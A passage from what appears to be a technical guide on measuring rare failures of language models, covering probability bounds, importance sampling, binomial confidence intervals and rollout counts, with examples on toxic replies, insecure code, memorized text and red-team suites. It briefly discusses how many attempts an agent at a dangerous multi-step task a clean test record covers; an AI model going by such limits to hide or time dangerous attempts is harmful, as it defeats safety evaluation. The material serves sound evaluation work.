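Wadhwa and colleagues compared their program, BEAVER, with their own implementation of the guided search. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved 47 risky and the guided search proved 20. But the comparison used the 10% threshold, and the guided search was designed for much rarer events.

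Proving that an event is rare is much harder than proving that it is possible. To show that a probability is at most one in a million, the unresolved probability must be below one in a million. On the code task with Qwen3-4B, a probability of 0.153 was still unresolved after more than 6,000 passes per prompt. Deterministic bounds can't show that a failure is rare enough to ignore unless replies are very short or the model is nearly deterministic.

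### Searching for near-copies of a book

A lower bound is more informative when a few completions account for most of the event's probability, as is often the case with memorized text. Cooper and colleagues wanted the probability that a model would reproduce a 50-token passage with at most a few changes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹² ways to replace up to two of the 50 tokens, which is too many to score.

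Sampling is possible but takes a lot of computation. Cooper and colleagues start to call a passage extractable at a probability of 0.001, and they estimate that measuring a probability that small reliably takes about 100,000 samples. The standard error is then about 0.0001, a tenth of the value being estimated. They wanted to test thousands of passages, so they looked for a method that needed less computation.

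A lower bound can be computed with an adapted version of beam search, an old technique for finding probable texts. The search starts from the prompt and extends it with each of the 40 tokens that top-k sampling allows. It keeps the 20 most probable prefixes, extends each with its own 40 allowed tokens, again keeps the 20 most probable, and so on. After the fiftieth token, it has up to 800 complete continuations with exact probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of those close enough to the book gives the lower bound. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, because it extends 20 texts at a time.

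The exact text of the *Gatsby* passage in the first section had probability 0.1431. When up to five token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) were allowed, this search gave a lower bound of 0.716 on the probability. For another passage from the book, with Llama 2 7B, the bound was about 0.01, which was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. Drawing only 20 samples produced no near-copies.

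The method works because a continuation with a substantial probability can't contain many unlikely tokens. Any token other than the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, and ten factors of one half multiply to less than 0.001, so a continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 can contain at most nine such tokens in 50 steps. It will often stay among the best 20 at every step, and always will if its probability is 0.05 or more, because at most 20 prefixes of the same length can each have a probability that high. But the search can miss an event whose probability is spread over thousands of very unlikely continuations.

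Counting near-copies put many more passages above the 0.001 threshold. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* reached it only when near-copies counted, and 1,289 of these had zero probability of appearing word for word under top-k sampling. In one such passage, the only difference was a space after a dash, and the near-copies had a total probability of 0.777. In a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, counting near-copies raised the share above the threshold for OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. The share stayed close to zero for passages written after the model's training data ended, which suggests that the search wasn't just finding text that any good model could guess.

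Cooper and colleagues also computed an upper bound. A version of their search discards any prefix that already differs too much from the book to end up as a near-copy. When it drops other prefixes to keep only the best 20, it adds their probabilities to a running total, and the upper bound is the lower bound plus this total. They describe this bound as "often loose". The total includes the full probability of each dropped prefix, even if almost all of its possible continuations would diverge from the book. With five edits allowed, no opening of five tokens can be ruled out, so the total includes the probability of every prefix that the search drops in the first five steps.

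### Sampling only completions that satisfy the event

We can estimate the remainder instead of treating it as unknown. With ordinary sampling, a rare event doesn't occur in most of the completions we draw. When certain tokens at certain positions define the event, we can draw only completions in which it occurs, then correct for having forced the outcome.

Boyd and colleagues do this one step at a time. At each position, they set the probability of every token that the event excludes to zero, rescale the others to sum to 1, and draw from the result. The distribution they draw from is a proposal, q, as opposed to the model's own distribution, p. Each completion x gets an importance weight, which is its probability under the model divided by its probability under the proposal:

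w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The average weight of the sampled completions estimates the event probability. The estimate is correct on average because each completion x is sampled with probability q(x) and contributes p(x) / q(x), so its expected contribution is p(x). The expected contributions of all completions in the event add up to the event probability.

Suppose we want the probability that a appears for the first time at the second token in the toy model. The first token must be b or c, which together have probability 0.9, so the proposal draws b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. The second token must be a. A completion that starts with b has weight 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and one that starts with c has weight 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The average is

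2/3 × 0.18 + 1/3 × 0.045 = 0.135,

which is the correct probability. We can measure the noise in each draw by its variance, the square of its standard deviation. A weighted draw has a variance of 0.0041, and a yes-or-no draw from the model has a variance of 0.117. One weighted draw is therefore worth about 29 ordinary ones.

The weight comes from multiplying together the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at each step, so it can never exceed 1. Weighted draws are therefore never noisier than the same number of ordinary draws. An ordinary draw is either 0 or 1, which gives the largest possible spread for values between 0 and 1 with a given average.

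The gain varies by question. When Boyd and colleagues used GPT-2 to estimate when a sentence would end, up to 30 tokens ahead, weighted sampling had about one sixth of the variance of ordinary sampling for the same computation. In their other tests, the advantage was largest for events a few steps ahead and shrank for later ones. The method also needs a list of allowed tokens for every step, and no such list can define an event like "gives harmful advice".

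### When to search and when to sample

Boyd and colleagues compared beam search with weighted sampling by using each to estimate when a given symbol would first appear. They trained small models on four kinds of sequence: product reviews by category, app use on phones, actions in online courses, and the characters of Shakespeare's works. They gave each method the same number of model calls and measured the relative absolute error (the distance between the estimate and the true value, divided by the true value). As they looked further ahead, the error of beam search grew rapidly on three of the four datasets, while that of weighted sampling grew much less.

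The next test used GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, on 100 openings from Wikipedia text. For a first appearance at the fourth token and about 1,000 model calls, the median error was 82% for beam search and 13% for weighted sampling. Since beam search gives a lower bound, an error of 82% means it found only 18% of the probability. An exact calculation would have taken far too long, so these errors were measured against estimates from a much longer run of weighted sampling.

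Beam search did badly here but well on memorized passages, and the likely reason is entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Boyd and colleagues computed it for completions drawn from the proposal:

H = −Σ q(x) log q(x)

A search can find most of the probability when the entropy is low, because a few completions account for most of it. High entropy spreads the probability over so many completions that no small set accounts for much. For example, if an event consists of 1,000 equally likely completions, a search that returns 20 of them finds 2% of the event's probability.

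High entropy harms weighted sampling much less, because weighted sampling can be accurate even with many completions if their weights are similar. Boyd and colleagues showed this by raising the temperature of the model of app use. As the entropy rose, the error of beam search approached 100%, while that of weighted sampling approached zero. At a very high temperature, every token has nearly the same probability, so every completion in the event has nearly the same weight, and a single draw gives almost the right answer.

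The two methods can also be combined. Boyd and colleagues' hybrid first runs a beam search and adds up the exact probabilities of the completions it finds. It then uses weighted sampling for the rest of the event:

estimate = exact sum + average weight of the sampled completions

The sampler must never draw a completion that the search has already found, or that completion would be counted twice. The program therefore sets the probabilities of those completions to zero in the proposal and rescales the remaining branches all the way up the tree. At each step, the search finds a natural break between the more and less probable prefixes and keeps the more probable ones. The hybrid of search and sampling was more accurate than either method alone on all four datasets and at every distance tested.

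The same idea can improve a tree like BEAVER's, even when the event isn't defined by tokens. After the program stops, we pick an unresolved leaf at random in proportion to its probability, let the model finish the reply from there, and check whether the event occurs. Repeating this gives

estimate = lower bound + unresolved probability × fraction of sampled replies with the event.

In the toy model, after expanding the root and b, the lower bound is 0.22 and the unresolved probability is 0.3, all of it under c. Each draw from the unresolved part then has a variance of 0.3² × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0043, compared with 0.180 for an ordinary draw. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, where the average gap was about 0.22, a hundred such draws on a typical prompt would give a standard error of at most 0.011, while a hundred ordinary rollouts would give at most 0.05. The draws must also cover the unlikely tokens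 that BEAVER drops, or the estimate will leave out their probability.

### Sampling the beginning and computing the end

Sometimes the last part of a calculation is easy even though the whole isn't. In those cases, we can sample the early tokens, compute the exact probability of the event given each sample, and average those probabilities.

In the toy model, we sample only the first token. If it is a, we record 1, because the event has already occurred. If it is b, we record 0.2, and if it is c, we record 0.05. The average is still 0.235, but the variance per draw falls from 0.180 to 0.070, so each draw adds as much precision as about 2.6 ordinary ones.

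The reduction comes from splitting the variance into two parts. Different first tokens give different chances of success, which contributes 0.070. Even with the first token fixed, the second is still random, and this contributes the other 0.110. Computing the last step exactly removes the second part and leaves the first untouched. (Boyd and colleagues' weights do the same thing when the question is only whether a particular token appears K steps from now. Nothing restricts the earlier tokens, so the weight is the model's probability of that token after the sampled opening.)

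As in the previous section, we can do this with reasoning models by sampling the reasoning and then scoring a fixed answer in one forward pass. Generating the reasoning may already have taken thousands of passes, so it is usually worth adding one more when the interface returns the probabilities.

When many different answers count, Wadhwa and colleagues bound the probability instead. They sampled 50 reasoning texts for each of ten prompts per task from two reasoning models, then ran BEAVER on the answer that followed each text to get a lower and an upper bound. We can average the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately to bound the overall rate. Both averages depend on the sampled reasoning texts, so each needs a confidence interval.

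Wadhwa and colleagues used the bounds to study whether a model's answer follows its reasoning. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check in 164 cases, but in 80 of these the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing it. In the cases they inspected, the draft ended before the line where the insecure code would go, so the mismatch may not mean that the model reasoned safely and then acted unsafely. The bounds on the answers were valid, but the security check was a poor test of what the model had decided in its reasoning.

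On the toxicity task, the same model decided to refuse in 301 reasoning texts, but BEAVER could prove only one of the answers safe. A refusal can be worded in many ways, each with a small probability, so most of the probability remained unresolved. Sampling a few dozen answers after each reasoning text and counting the toxic ones would probably have been more informative.

How much computation to spend on the answer depends on whether the variance comes mostly from the reasoning or from the answer itself. For the other model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the answers to nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some reasoning texts and safe after others. Computing the answer's probability exactly can't remove that variation. Wadhwa and colleagues allowed up to 2,500 forward passes to bound the probability of a risky answer after one reasoning text. The same number would generate two more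 complete rollouts with 1,000 tokens of reasoning each. If the reasoning largely determines the answer, the extra rollouts are the better use of the computation.

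## What confidence interval belongs on a sampled rate?

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times on one prompt, and in three runs the model deletes a file it should have left alone. The observed rate is 3 per 1,000, but the true rate could easily be half or twice that. Several formulas can be used to put a range around the observed rate, and they give noticeably different ranges for rare events.

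The formulas in this section assume that the evaluator used one prompt, fixed the number of rollouts in advance and saw at least one event, and that the rollouts were independent. (Pooling many prompts, or stopping early because the results look good, calls for other methods.) The number of events then follows the binomial distribution. If the true rate is p, the probability of exactly k events in n rollouts is

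P(X = k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k rollouts show the event.

### Four intervals for 3 events in 1,000

Let x be the number of events seen and p̂ = x/n the observed rate. For a 95% interval, z = 1.96.

The Wald interval, or normal approximation, is the rough recipe from the first section:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 3 events in 1,000, the standard error is 0.00173 and the interval runs from −0.0004 to 0.0064. A rate can't be negative, so people often cut the interval off at zero. The upper end is the bigger problem, because the standard error is calculated from the observed rate. An evaluator who happens to see too few events therefore gets an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

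Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this by checking each possible true rate p separately. A rate belongs in the interval if the observed rate is within z standard errors of it, and the standard error is the one that p itself would produce:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n.

Take p = 0.008, which is outside the Wald interval. If that were the true rate, the standard error would be 0.0028, and the observed 0.003 would be only 1.8 standard errors away, so 0.008 stays in. The condition is a quadratic in p, and solving it gives both ends of the interval:

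[x + z²/2 ± z × √(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²).

The midpoint is a weighted average of p̂ and one half (Anglin, 2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*). Since z² is about 4, the midpoint is roughly the rate we would get after adding two events and two non-events to the data.

Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution itself in place of the normal approximation. Its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which x or more would occur only 2.5% of the time:

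P(X ≤ x | upper limit) = 0.025 and P(X ≥ x | lower limit) = 0.025.

Software finds these limits with the beta distribution, a distribution over rates between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. If B(q; a, b) is the value with a share q of the distribution below it, the limits are

B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) and B(0.975; x + 1, n − x).

The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics, and the reasoning behind it is below. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives its limits, which look very similar:

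B(0.025; x + ½, n − x + ½) and B(0.975; x + ½, n − x + ½).

The table gives all four intervals for 3 events in 1,000 rollouts, as events per 1,000. The last column is each method's actual coverage if the true rate is 3 per 1,000.

| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit | Actual coverage at a true rate of 3 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.39 | 6.39 | 80% |
| Wilson | 1.02 | 8.78 | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.62 | 8.74 | 99% |
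| Jeffreys | 0.85 | 7.98 | 92% |

We calculate the last column by working out the interval for every possible count, then adding up the binomial probabilities of the counts whose interval contains 3 per 1,000. The Wald interval contains the true rate only when the evaluator sees between 2 and 8 events. With one event, its upper limit is 2.96 per 1,000, just too low, and with none, it shrinks to a single point at zero. Those two outcomes have a combined probability of 20%.

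### How the intervals perform in small evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured actual coverage by simulation. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, running 200 evaluations at each size, for a total of 80,000. They then computed several kinds of interval for each evaluation and counted how many contained the true rate.

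With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and their coverage was worse with fewer questions. The Wilson intervals and a Bayesian interval came close to the claimed coverage at every sample size. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues also computed intervals for real models on a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, where some Wald intervals extended below 0 or above 1 and others had zero width.

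The 7.5% miss rate, compared with the 5% the interval claims, is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Only one in a hundred of those rates is below 0.01, so the average hardly reflects rare events. The paper's title warns against using the normal approximation with fewer than "a few hundred" datapoints, but even 1,000 rollouts can be too few. At a true rate of 3 per 1,000, the table shows coverage of only 80%, because the approximation depends on the number of events and 1,000 rollouts provide only about three.

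Anglin's simulations, which used samples of 10 to 250 and true rates from 0.5 to 0.95, gave similar results. At the higher rates with samples below 50, the Wald interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The same results apply to low rates, because swapping the labels "event" and "no event" turns a rate of 0.95 into 0.05.

The most detailed comparison is in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which presents the Python package evalstats. For yes-or-no outcomes, Arawjo ran 2,000 simulations for each combination of true rate (12 values between 0.02 and 0.98) and sample size (up to 100). Arawjo also used results from real models on large benchmarks, treating the score on the whole benchmark as the truth, drawing small random samples of questions, and checking whether the interval from each sample contained that score.

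| Interval | Average coverage, simulated | Lowest coverage, simulated | Average width, simulated | Average coverage, real data | Average width, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 | 90.6% | 0.240 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 | 95.8% | 0.246 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.202 | 95.6% | 0.244 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 | 97.5% | 0.272 |

Samples with no events help explain the 16.6%. At a true rate of 0.02, about 74% of samples of 15 contain no event, and each of those gives a Wald interval of zero width. The Wald interval did better on the real data, probably because fewer of the benchmark scores were so close to 0 or 1.

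These were samples of benchmark questions, while our evaluator has repeated rollouts of one prompt. The binomial calculation is the same for independent yes-or-no results, so the ranking should still hold. But the lowest rate simulated was 0.02, and many failures that safety evaluators care about are far rarer.

Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem. A bootstrap interval is found by resampling the observed results many times, with replacement, and measuring how much the rate varies. In Arawjo's simulations, the simplest version had 82.5% coverage, almost the same as the Wald interval. Data with too few events produce resamples with too few events, so the method has the same main fault as the Wald interval.

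### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

No method gives exactly 95% coverage at every true rate. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) attributes this to the number of events being a whole number. When a small change in the true rate takes it outside the interval for some count, coverage drops abruptly by the probability of that count.

A designer of intervals has to choose between at least 95% coverage at every true rate and about 95% coverage on average. The Clopper-Pearson interval meets the first aim, so its coverage is above 95% at most rates. Wilson and Jeffreys intervals meet the second, so their coverage is below 95% at some rates. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) treats these aims as separate and says that average coverage is preferable for some applications.

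Statisticians tend to favour intervals that have the correct coverage on average. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) recommends Clopper-Pearson when it is essential to be conservative, but says that most practical cases don't require this. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and Arawjo chooses Wilson. In Arawjo's simulations, Clopper-Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, Clopper-Pearson would need roughly a fifth more rollouts to match Wilson's width.

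The case for average coverage is strong when someone reports many rates, such as a table of 40 models or a weekly monitoring figure. Some intervals will have 92% coverage and others 97%, but overall about 95% will contain their true rates, so the narrower intervals are an advantage.

It's weaker for a single claim about a rare event, because the true rate is one fixed number and may well be one where coverage is poor. With 1,000 rollouts and a true rate of 0.17 per 1,000, the Wilson interval's coverage is only 84%, because a single event raises its lower limit to 0.177 per 1,000, just above the true rate. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) found similar dips in coverage at rates near 0 and 1 for samples of 100. If a company will release a model based on one interval, guaranteed coverage is worth the extra width.

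### What a prior adds

Unlike a confidence interval, a 95% Bayesian interval does have a 95% chance of containing the true rate, provided we accept a starting assumption.

The assumption is a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the experiment. Multiplying each rate's prior density by the probability of seeing x events in n rollouts at that rate, then rescaling the result to total 1, gives the posterior. The arithmetic is easy if the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, because the posterior is then also a beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x. The prior acts like a events and b non-events added to the data. Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end of the posterior gives a 95% interval.

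The uniform prior has a = b = 1 and treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = ½ and puts more weight near 0 and 1. For 3 events in 1,000, in events per 1,000, they give:

| | Lower limit | Upper limit | Probability that the rate is below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1.09 | 8.73 | 74% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.85 | 7.98 | 81% |

The two lower limits differ by 29% and the upper limits by 9%. The priors differ by only half an event, but that is a lot when there are three events. The choice hardly matters with 30 events in 10,000 rollouts, where the intervals are 2.11 to 4.28 and 2.07 to 4.22 per 1,000.

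The last column shows the main use of Bayesian intervals. An evaluator often wants the probability that the rate is below some threshold, which a posterior can provide and a confidence interval can't. An honest report of the 74% would also give the 81%.

Both priors are meant to be neutral, but neither is neutral for rare events. The uniform prior gives a total probability of only 1% to rates below 0.01, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 6%. Few people testing whether a well-trained model deletes files at random would start with those probabilities. The uniform prior favours high rates, so its upper limit is cautious. That limit, 8.73, almost equals the Clopper-Pearson limit of 8.74 because the two formulas differ by a single non-event.

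Bowyer and colleagues tested what happens when the prior is wrong. They kept the uniform prior but drew the true rates from distributions centred near 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83. The intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the samples grew, which is reassuring for ordinary benchmarks. At very low rates, though, the intervals can miss the true rate too often. Even if no event occurs in 1,000 rollouts, the uniform prior gives a lower limit of 0.025 per 1,000, so the interval will never contain a true rate of 0.01 per 1,000. The particle physics paper mentions this flaw of Bayesian intervals, and the usual remedy is to set the lower limit to zero when there are no events.

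A prior can also contain real information. Suppose an evaluator expects about 1 event per 1,000 from experience with an earlier version of the model, and trusts this as much as 1,000 new rollouts. A beta prior with a = 1 and b = 999 expresses that. After 3 events in 1,000 rollouts, the interval runs from 0.55 to 4.38 per 1,000, so the upper limit is half what the neutral priors give. The calculation is legitimate, but half of the evidence now rests on the assumption that the new version resembles the old one, which is often the point in dispute in a safety claim.

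### One-sided limits

A safety claim puts a maximum on a rate, such as how often a model deletes files, so it needs the upper limit of the confidence interval. The lower limit matters when a tester wants to show that a rate is at least some value, for example that a model leaks passwords at least once in 2,000 attempts.

A two-sided interval splits its permitted 5% of misses between the two ends. A one-sided limit puts all 5% at one end, so it can sit closer to the observed rate. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer events would occur 5% of the time:

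upper limit = B(0.95; x + 1, n − x).

For 3 events in 1,000, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 7.74 per 1,000, compared with 8.74 for the upper end of the two-sided interval. The evaluator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10 per 1,000, but not that it is below 5 per 1,000, even though they observed only 3 events. They must choose a one-sided limit before seeing the data, because a limit whose direction is chosen afterwards can be wrong on either side.

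Good two-sided coverage doesn't guarantee a good upper limit. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) looks at each end separately and notes that Wilson's method looks better in the usual two-sided plots. In the earlier example with a true rate of 3 per 1,000, the Wilson interval misses only when the evaluator sees seven or more events. The interval then lies entirely above the truth, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Nearly all of the Wald interval's misses lie below the truth and make the model look safer than it is.

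For the same 3 events in 1,000, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 7.48 per 1,000 with Wilson's formula (using z = 1.645) and 7.02 with the Jeffreys prior. Both are lower than the Clopper-Pearson limit, but neither method guarantees a miss rate of at most 5%. Suppose that the true rate is 2 per 1,000. A sample of 1,000 then has a 13.5% chance of containing no events, in which case the Jeffreys upper limit is 1.92 per 1,000 and the evaluator declares the model safer than it is. A safety claim should normally rest on the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, which misses at most 5% of the time whatever the true rate.

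### Comparing two models on one prompt

Suppose that model A deletes the file in 3 of 1,000 rollouts and model B in 12 of 1,000. The Wilson intervals are 1.02 to 8.78 per 1,000 for A and 6.88 to 20.86 for B, so they overlap. Arawjo lists reading overlapping error bars by eye as a common practice that doesn't answer whether the rates differ. Many readers would still conclude from the overlap that the models might well have the same rate.

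The trouble is that overlap is too strict a test. If both intervals extend a distance h on either side of their estimates, they separate only when the estimates are more than 2h apart. But the errors in two independent estimates partly cancel, and the uncertainty in the difference is √(h² + h²), or about 1.41h. Any gap between 1.41h and 2h is therefore convincing evidence of a difference, although the intervals overlap. For two models with the same moderate rate, 95% intervals fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, so someone who waits for a clear gap will overlook many real differences. (If the intervals don't overlap, it's safe to conclude that the rates differ.)

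The remedy is to compute an interval for the difference itself. Newcombe's hybrid score interval, from 1998, builds one from the two Wilson intervals. With l and u for each model's lower and upper Wilson limits, the limits for B's rate minus A's are

lower = (p̂_B − p̂_A) − √((p̂_B − l_B)² + (u_A − p̂_A)²)

upper = (p̂_B − p̂_A) + √((u_B − p̂_B)² + (p̂_A − l_A)²).

The lower limit combines how far B's rate could be below its estimate with how far A's could be above its own, because both would shrink the difference. In the example, the interval runs from 1.3 to 18.1 per 1,000. It excludes zero, so the data do show that B deletes the file more often.

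Bowyer and colleagues mention Newcombe's interval but object that it is harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. They prefer to draw a few thousand values from each model's posterior, subtract them in pairs and take the middle 95% of the differences. In their simulations this interval had close to the claimed coverage at every sample size, while the Wald interval for the difference fell far short in small samples. The same draws give the probability that B's rate is higher than A's, which is about 99% in the example with uniform priors. They also give an interval for the ratio of the two rates, here from about 1.2 to 13, so B could be slightly worse than A or ten times worse.

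Many published methods for comparing models assume that both were tested on the same questions, and they gain precision by pairing the results question by question. Arawjo's recommended intervals for differences are of this type. These methods don't suit repeated runs of one prompt, because the 17th rollout of model A has no connection to the 17th rollout of model B.

Comparing more than two models raises the chance of at least one false alarm. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which raises the confidence level of each interval to 0.95^(1/m) for m comparisons. Five models make ten pairs, so each interval needs a level of 99.5%, and z in the Wilson formula rises from 1.96 to 2.80. At that level, the interval for the difference between our two models would include zero.

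## How many rollouts are enough, and what do zero events show?

Measuring how often something happens takes many more rollouts than finding out whether it happens at all. The calculations below again assume independent rollouts of one prompt, except where they concern a test suite.

### Rollouts needed to measure a rate

An error of 0.001 hardly matters if the true rate is 0.2, but it makes the estimate useless if the true rate is 0.0005. For rare events it is therefore more sensible to set a target for the relative error r, which is the standard error divided by the rate p:

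r = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

Solving for n gives the number of rollouts:

n = (1 − p)/(p r²).

Estimating a probability of p = 0.001 with a relative error of r = 10% takes 0.999/(0.001 × 0.01) = 99,900 rollouts, which would contain about 100 events. For any rare event, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, so four events give about 50% and 10,000 give about 1%.

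A relative error of 10% means one standard error is 10% of the estimate, so the 95% interval extends about 20% either side. For an estimate of 1 per 1,000, that is about 0.8 to 1.2 per 1,000. Narrowing the interval to 10% either side takes nearly 384,000 rollouts.

Seeing the event once takes far fewer. The chance of at least one event in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

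For p = 0.001 this is 2,995 rollouts, about a thirty-third of the number needed for a relative error of 10%.

| True rate | 95% chance of at least one event | Relative error of 50% | Relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 36 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 396 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3,996 | 99,900 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 39,996 | 999,900 |

The smaller number of rollouts is enough for someone who only wants an example of the failure, but it is too small to estimate the rate precisely. One event in 2,995 rollouts gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.008 to 1.86 per 1,000, and the upper end is about 220 times the lower.

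### The upper limit after zero events

If no event occurs, the estimated rate is zero and so is the standard error calculated from it. To get a useful limit, we ask how high the true rate could be before a result with no events becomes surprising. At rate p, the probability of no events in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α, the error we are willing to accept, gives

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n).

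With zero events in 1,000 rollouts (x = 0) and α = 0.05, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit from the previous section is 2.99 per 1,000.

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to exp(−np), so the limit is about −ln(α)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. It is slightly cautious, giving 15% for 20 rollouts when the exact limit is 13.9%. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 3.7 for the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of a miss at that end.

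*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested reusable robot skills in exams of 100 episodes and counted how often each skill triggered a safety abort. Seven skills had no aborts, but one of them later aborted in reuse. With zero aborts in 100 episodes, the two-sided upper limit on the abort rate is 3.6%. A skill that aborts 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without an abort, and one that aborts 3% of the time has a 5% chance.

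A rule that allows no events also fails many models whose true rate is below the threshold. Suppose an evaluator wants to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%. With no events, 299 rollouts are enough, but a model with a true rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of passing. A larger sample that allows a few events improves that chance. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit is also below 1% with at most one event in 473 rollouts, two in 628 or three in 773. The model with a rate of 0.2% passes the 773-rollout test 93% of the time, while a model with a rate of 1% or more still passes at most 5% of the time. The evaluator has to choose one of these sizes before starting.

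### What a clean red-team suite shows

Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave, often with a fixed suite of harmful requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated what zero harmful replies would show for eight widely used suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts.

If the true rate of harmful replies is 0.001, the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT suite have a 73.1% chance of producing no harmful replies, and the 520 prompts of AdvBench have a 59.4% chance. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites contains. At a true rate of 0.01, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

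Even when a suite is too small to rule out a rate of 0.001, a clean result still gives an upper limit. For 520 prompts it is 0.57%, or one in 174, and for 2,100 it is 0.14%, or one in 701. I think developers should always report this limit, since it costs nothing and stops readers from taking "no harmful replies" for a rate of zero. (A reported 0% may not even be a count of zero. As *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes, we can't tell without the denominator and the rounding rule.)

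All these figures assume nearly independent trials with the same rate. Many suites contain groups of prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a group will probably refuse the others. Zero events are then more likely at any given average rate, so the true upper limits are higher than the formula gives.

The independence assumption fails completely if someone counts each message as a trial when it depends on earlier replies. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has made one attempt to break the model. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second independent trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and shares no information with the first.

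### Zero successes at each step of a long task

For agents, the upper limit on the risk from one attempt may be far from the risk that matters. Some developers split a dangerous task into milestones, start the agent at each one, and count how often it reaches the next, but in use the agent might make many attempts at the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts a test record with zero events covers in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*.

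Their example has four milestones and ten failed attempts at each. If the success probability is the same at every milestone, the formula above with 40 trials and α = 0.025 gives an upper limit of 8.8%. The agent's chance of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000.

Now suppose that every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it needs four successes in a row. If each try at a single milestone counts as an attempt, there are 166 points in 169 attempts where a run of four could end. The agent's chance of completing the task is therefore at most 166 × 0.00006, or 1%. But if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, any four successes will do, and the upper limit on its chance of getting them is already above 1% at 11 attempts. The same 40 failures therefore support a 1% limit for 169 attempts if a failure erases progress, but for only 10 if it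 doesn't.

Both results also assume that the agent's chance of reaching a milestone is never higher in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its failures could easily violate this, and the test provides no evidence about whether the assumption holds.

### "None observed" and "cannot happen"

No number of rollouts without the event can show that it is impossible, because a low enough nonzero rate would probably have produced the same result. After a million rollouts with no events, a rate of one in ten million is still plausible. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) therefore suggests choosing a tolerance first, such as 1%, and claiming only that the rate is below it.

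*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to say "I don't know" when none of 16 sampled answers to a question is correct. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, it has an 18.5% chance of giving no correct answer in 16 samples. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this boundary between known and unknown questions is empirical and depends on the number of samples, so having no correct answer in 16 doesn't establish that the model lacks the knowledge.

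A stronger claim needs information from outside the sample, most convincingly a reason why the event can't occur. An agent without permission to delete a file can't delete it, whatever text the model produces, provided the permissions work. If the decoding scheme blocks a token, no output can contain it. Unless the decoding scheme blocks tokens, a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every text within the length limit is possible in principle.

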